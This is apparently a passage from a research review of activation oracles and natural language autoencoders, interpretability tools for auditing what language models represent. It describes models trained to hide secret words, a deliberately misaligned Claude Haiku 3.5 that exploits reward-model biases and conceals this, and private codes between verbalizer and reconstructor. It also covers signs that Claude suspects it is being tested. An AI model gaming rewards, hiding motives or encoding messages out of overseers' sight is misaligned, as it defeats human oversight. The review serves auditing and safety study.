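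This is a reasonable defence of the low scores, though it also makes the test less informative about oracles. Shuffling doesn't change how common each answer is overall, so the gain from 5% to 14% should also be compared with always guessing the most common answer. On yes-or-no questions, oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the targets themselves. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the oracles may have access to information that is hard for the targets to use. If so, we learn more from the oracles about what the activations contain than about how the targets produce their answers.

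The training data may partly explain the failures that Li and colleagues found. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), which Karvonen co-wrote, argues that many answers in the LatentQA dataset are hard to retrieve from the activations, so training on them teaches little beyond reconstructing the text and may reward guessing. The paper instead uses questions about conversations that are hard to answer from the preceding text alone, and reports more specific answers. Natural language autoencoders don't need example answers, because their training checks whether a description is good enough to rebuild the activations.

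Other researchers have also found that the choice of training data matters. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares two oracles trained by the same method on different data. They averaged 0.849 and 0.817 on five tests of detecting a model's behaviour, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The oracle with the lower average was much better at detecting reward hacking (0.950 against 0.808), in which a model games the way its work is scored, but worse on the other four tests.

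### Learned blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a suspect model's own activations can make the oracle worse at finding what that model is hiding.

Researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained an oracle on each copy's activations, using the same questions and answers as for an oracle trained on the original Qwen. The table shows the results for copies that were trained only on the word game and would give hints. A close answer could be a related word or a clue.

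| Oracle trained on | Exact word | Exact or close answer |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Some of the activations came from replies that contained hints, so an oracle could have reconstructed the hint and guessed the word. This can't fully explain the high scores, because the oracle trained on the original model also did well when the targets wrote uninformative text. All the oracles did worse on targets trained to refuse requests for the word, and the oracles' scores were closer together.

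The oracle's blind spot depends on which word was hidden during its training rather than on which model it is reading. The researchers trained more target models, each hiding both "leaf" and "moon". Oracles that had trained on a model hiding "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and oracles that had trained on a model hiding "moon" did the reverse. The oracle probably learned to disregard the hidden word because that word affected the activations throughout training but was never the right answer.

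A linear probe on a late layer of the oracle could still identify the hidden word far more often than the 20% expected from guessing. But Bersia and Gaintseva warn that their probes on the targets may have detected which trained copy the activations came from, rather than the word itself, and the same could be true of the probe on the oracle. More convincingly, when they undid the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 only, it again gave the hidden word a higher probability. The oracle had evidently taken in information about the word and learned not to report it.

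The study covers one base model and five words, so it does not show how common such blind spots are. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this particular blind spot by training on the original model. But the absence of something from an oracle's answers is still poor evidence that the target model does not represent it.

### When to believe an oracle

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrong and were never trained to express uncertainty. Torrielli and colleagues therefore tested whether any measure of confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones. One measure was the confidence, from 0 to 100, that the oracle reported when asked. Another was how often it gave the same answer in 20 attempts. In the last two columns of the table, 0.5 means the measure is useless and 1 means it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

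| Model | Right word, free answer | Right word, choosing from a list of 20 | Written confidence | Agreement over 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The oracles' written confidence was useless for judging whether an answer was correct. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle reported higher confidence on average when it was wrong. Agreement between attempts was a much better guide.

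Most of the oracles' wrong free answers were words such as "secret" or "password". In a third to half of those cases, the oracle still ranked the right word first on the list of 20. But an auditor looking for an unknown secret has no such list. The auditor also can't easily choose the best layer to read from, because that requires knowing some of the answers. For Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy in one test of different layers was 6% halfway through the network and 41% three-quarters of the way through.

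If a verbalizer were well calibrated, an auditor would know how often to expect right answers, but not where those answers come from. A verbalizer could be perfectly calibrated even if it reconstructed the text and answered from its own knowledge.

### The controls a verbalizer needs

| Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The answer follows from the input text | Put the same question to the same model with only the text |
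| The verbalizer reconstructed the text | Answer the question from text reconstructed from the activations |
| The verbalizer already knew the fact | Use a target that has learned different facts, and one that has not learned any |
| The verbalizer guessed from a short list | Compare with the most common answer, allowing as many attempts as the verbalizer gets |
| The question suggested the answer | Reword the question and suggest wrong answers |
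| The verbalizer has learned to leave something out | Plant known facts in the target and check that the verbalizer reports them |

One experiment can cover several of these. Li and colleagues suggest choosing cases where the target and the verbalizer would respond differently to the same input, then checking whether the target's activations change the verbalizer's answer. The test using 20 models with secret words is similar. The models read identical text and differ only in what they have learned, so neither the text nor the verbalizer's general knowledge can explain why the verbalizer gives the right word for each model.

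A verbalizer that passes every control in the table might still be inferring "leaf" from a target that represents only "green" and "tree". To find out, researchers would need to change the target's activations. If the target represents the word itself and uses it to choose hints, replacing "leaf" with "moon" in those activations should make it give hints about the moon.

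## Testing descriptions by rebuilding the activations

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can be trained without the questions and known answers that an activation oracle needs. It turns an activation into a written description, turns the description back into an activation, and learns from the difference between the original and rebuilt activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026).

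### How the two models train

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives the activations $h$ at one token, from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the target in most of the experiments, and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor is cut off after that layer. It reads only the description and returns its own estimate $R(z)$ of the activations. Both train to reduce the average squared error:

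$$L = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\big],$$

where $V$ is the verbalizer and every $h$ is first rescaled to the same length. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than returning the average activation $\bar h$ every time, and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly.

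Unmodified copies of the target model write nonsense when they receive an activation in place of a word, so training starts with descriptions written by another model. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at random points and listed the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these lists from the activation at the last token of each passage, and the reconstructor learned to rebuild the activation from the list. After this stage, the reconstructions usually had a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4.

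In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes its own descriptions instead of learning from Claude's lists. It gets a higher reward the closer the reconstructor comes to the activation, and a penalty keeps its writing close to the style it learned in the first stage. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions by ordinary regression. The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

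### How the activations correct a description

Testing a description by rebuilding the activation from it partly answers the objection that training fits a readout only to labels that people supply. It also provides some of the pushback that c.trout found missing from a reporter's training, because the verbalizer earns less reward when its description leaves out a large part of the activation.

Suppose two plans for the SmartVault lead to the same video, but the diamond is safe under one and stolen under the other, and the predictor's activations are $h_1$ and $h_2$. A human simulator would describe both in the same words, so the reconstructor would have to return the same estimate for both. If the two are equally common, its best estimate is the midpoint, and the error is

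$$\tfrac14\lVert h_1 - h_2\rVert^2$$

in each case. Two different descriptions could bring the error down to zero. The verbalizer therefore has a reason to distinguish the cases, although nobody has labelled them.

But a reconstruction can be accurate even when the descriptions are false. If the verbalizer wrote "safe" for the stolen diamond and "stolen" for the safe one, the reconstructor could learn the swap and the error would still be zero. Only the English the two models already know, the initial descriptions and the penalty on changes of style discourage such a swap. The initial descriptions are guesses by a model that saw the text but not the activations. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work finding that different initial descriptions can lead to similar reconstruction accuracy but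 claims that differ in plausibility.

### Private codes

The Alignment Research Center had worried that a reporter rewarded for helping a second model would pass it information in a private code. Something like this happened in early experiments that skipped the initial training. Some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text while the FVE rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in the finished NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, got a similar result for a released NLA that describes Qwen2.5-7B's activations. A model not used in the NLA's training rewrote 60 descriptions. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the distance to the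 reconstruction from another conversation's description, while shuffling the individual words moved it by 15.2%. About 5% of the rewrites moved it by more than 25%, even though a judge model rated their meaning as unchanged.

But a paraphrase keeps every claim, so it would also keep the swap of "safe" and "stolen". *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) used a test that can catch such codes. The models were small and the texts were filled-in templates, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on words that were false.

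Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. Changing a claim in the affected parts of the description had altered the original reconstructor's output in 53% to 89% of cases, but it altered the new one's in only 8% to 23%. True claims still affected the new reconstructor's output, so the drop wasn't just a sign that it used descriptions less well overall. The false words had acquired a meaning specific to the original verbalizer and reconstructor. These were toy models, and nobody has shown that the Claude NLAs use such codes, but paraphrasing could not have ruled them out.

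### Restating the text

A verbalizer could also score well by copying the input, since different texts give different activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that descriptions are under 500 tokens, which is too short to copy many of the training texts in full. But the descriptions do sometimes quote sentences word for word, and a good summary of the text might be enough for a fairly high FVE.

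Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests of how informative the descriptions are do not rule this out. On one set of classification questions, the accuracy of answers based on the Opus 4.6 descriptions rose from 83% to 86% during reinforcement learning. However, they acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all their tests of this kind. These scores are useful for tracking an NLA's progress, but they don't pass the text-only control that verbalizers need.

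### Hidden motives

Facts missing from the text make a better test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training included invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this.

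AI agents had to find the common motive behind this model's odd habits. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, agents succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, which included the invented ones, the NLA gave no benefit, because a search for "reward model" found the answer almost at once.

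The NLA never trained on the invented documents, but both of its halves began as copies of the misaligned model, which had trained on them. The verbalizer could therefore have named the motive using information already in its weights. However, an NLA trained on a later layer often named individual biases but did not mention reward models. If the verbalizer were only repeating information from its weights, the choice of layer should have mattered less.

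Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by using verbalizers that had no connection with the secrets. For each of four language models, they took 20 copies trained to conceal different words. They gave each copy and its original the same neutral prompt, subtracted one set of activations from the other,

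$$\Delta = h_{\text{copy}} - h_{\text{original}},$$

and gave the difference to an NLA trained only on the original model's ordinary activations.

A preliminary experiment tested whether a verbalizer can handle arithmetic on activations. It combined the activations for three words, in the style of "king − man + woman", and looked for the fourth word in the description. At the best token position, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the right word, and almost none named the subtracted word.

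For most of the copies, at least one description of the difference named the secret word. The best positions were often before the user's message, where every copy of a given model had read identical text. Only the activations could therefore have revealed which word belonged to which copy, as in the secret-word test of activation oracles. Some words were exceptions, such as "book", which the verbalizers named for nearly every copy.

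The results were weaker when the task was to describe what training had changed in three models trained on harmful advice or enthusiasm for extreme sports. An AI judge gave the NLA's findings an average of 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 5. Activation oracles scored 3.18, and a method that combines untrained readouts with steering scored 3.55. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80.

### False claims

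NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, claims that sound plausible but are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included the name of a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed "roughly flat" across training.

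Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models. As the FVE increased, so did an index that averaged the share of unsupported claims with the number of writing defects, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. The two findings are compatible, since they come from different models and different measures. The share of unsupported claims rose by at most about 11 percentage points and ended near 80%, so most of the problem was already there after the initial training. The way that training was done may partly explain this, because another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, wrote the initial descriptions in these runs as summaries of the text, and the verbalizer had to imitate their detail from a single activation.

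In four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, Lek and colleagues found that the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims they could check. A claim without support in the text can still be accurate about the target, so this is not quite the rate at which descriptions misrepresent it. For example, before an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian although the text gave no clear reason to. Those mentions, which looked like confabulation, led researchers to faulty training data that paired English translations of prompts with answers in the original language.

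If false claims made reconstruction worse, training should remove them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting one claim at a time. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and among false claims, deleting those related to the text harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones, though both effects were noisy. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that we would expect this order if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the right subject, since true claims are the closest on average. A claim that names the wrong Korean king, for example, still indicates that the subject is Korean history.

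In Denamganaï's tests, the NLA's own description of an activation gave a closer reconstruction than a description of a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. Another model then changed one claim in each description, for example by turning "trademark" into "copyright". The original gave a closer reconstruction than the altered version only 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47.1% to 72.8%), where chance is 50%. On average, changing one claim increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

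The test assumes that the original descriptions were true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims from Anthropic's NLA on the same language model were unsupported or contradicted, so many of these comparisons may have been between two false claims. In that case, a result near 50% would not show that the reconstructor ignores truth, but it would still show that a good score for the whole description is weak evidence for any one claim in it. Dingeto reached a similar conclusion after changing 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA. Only about 2% of the changes clearly affected the reconstruction, though the real share is probably higher because the method is not very sensitive.

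### Whether the network uses what the description mentions

The small AND network shows why even a perfect reconstruction doesn't settle this question. Its hidden units are $(x_1, x_2, x_1x_2)$, and its output depends only on the third. The table gives the best possible FVE for four kinds of true description, assuming that all four inputs are equally likely and the activations are not rescaled.

| What the description gives | Best FVE | Does the output layer use it? |
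|---|---|---|
| Whether exactly one input is on | 0.09 | No |
| Whether the first input is on | 0.45 | No |
| Whether both inputs are on | 0.52 | Yes |
| The value of each input | 1.00 | Only whether both are on |

The description that matches what the network uses scores about half as well as a plain copy of the input. Adding the false claim "and the network is about to compute XOR" to the copy would still give a score of 1 if the reconstructor ignored the claim.

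Šekrst and Geld give a similar example in words. A description places an activation among words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The placement alone may be enough to rebuild the activation. The added claim, which is the explanation, earns reward only if it makes the reconstruction more accurate, whether or not the claim is true.

A high FVE on new texts therefore meets the criterion of information, because the description must contain much of what distinguishes one activation from another. It also shows that a single mapping from words to activations works for many texts, although that mapping is a large language model and so is very flexible. It doesn't show that each claim in the description is true or that the network uses what the claim describes.

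Accurate reconstruction also doesn't show how much of a description the verbalizer inferred itself. "The user lives in London" is a compact way to convey British spelling, prices in pounds and a complaint about the Tube, so training may reward that conclusion even if the target model never inferred it.

To test use, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions and changed the target's activations to match. Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the descriptions already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit words with mouse words, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the target's own activations:

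$$h' = h + \alpha\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z)}{\lVert R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z)\rVert}.$$

About half the time, the model switched to a rhyme such as "mouse" or "house". The reconstructor's directions evidently affect the target model, but pushing it towards "mouse" might produce that word whether or not it had been planning to write "rabbit". Replacing the activation entirely with the version rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

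In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, without inserting the desired answer, and added the resulting difference between the rebuilt activations at a single token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captures a belief behind the choice. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the choice, but point out that it could respond to the edit in the same way if it represented the instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer. The original behaviour was also fragile and did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

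The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's measurements of whether Claude suspects it is being tested. Anthropic reports that descriptions showed signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate rose when researchers steered the model towards suspicion and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

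### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues trace part of the trouble to asking for a single best estimate. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and a description narrows this to right or left. It has ruled out half of the possibilities, but the average of the other two is still zero. For activations and estimates of length 1, the lowest possible average error is

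$$\min_{u}\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - u\rVert^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\,\big\lVert \mathbb{E}[h \mid z]\big\rVert,$$

which is 2 with or without the description. The verbalizer gets no reward for a true and informative statement.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the activation and gives the reconstructor both the noisy version $x_\lambda$ and the description. If the noisy activation lies somewhere between right and up, learning that the original was horizontal settles the matter. The reward is

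$$-\frac12\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_\lambda, \lambda, z)\big\rVert^2\,d\lambda,$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise and $\lambda$ is the logarithm of the ratio of signal to noise. The table shows the percentage of checkable claims that the text contradicted or did not support.

| Model | Original method, repeated | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
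| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3 | 72.8 |

The descriptions were about as useful as before for answering questions about the text and the model's behaviour. Flow-NLA mostly prevented the rise in false claims during reinforcement learning, but well over half of the checkable claims were still unsupported. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-NLA's reward has no term for truth.

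Blasi Núñez and colleagues instead added a bonus for naming the right word, either the secret or the answer to an analogy. They trained on six of the models with secret words and tested on seven others. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, and descriptions still rarely named another model's secret. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The bonus again requires outside labels, because someone has to know the training models' secrets. Qwen's improvement on new words suggests that its verbalizer got better at reading differences rather than memorising the six answers.

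Dingeto changes the target instead. While it trains, small linear probes train alongside it, and the combined loss is

$$L_{\text{language}} + w\,L_{\text{probes}},$$

so the target learns to keep chosen facts easy to read. In the toy experiments, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time and developed no private codes. On Pythia-160M, a real but small language model, they stated them correctly only 44% to 46% of the time. A separately trained probe was more reliable. Dingeto edited descriptions to contain lies while keeping their reconstruction scores high, and the probe distinguished true claims from false ones with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing. For a target without the extra training, the score was 0.51. The method has to change the network's weights, so it can make a future model easier to check but can't explain one that already exists.
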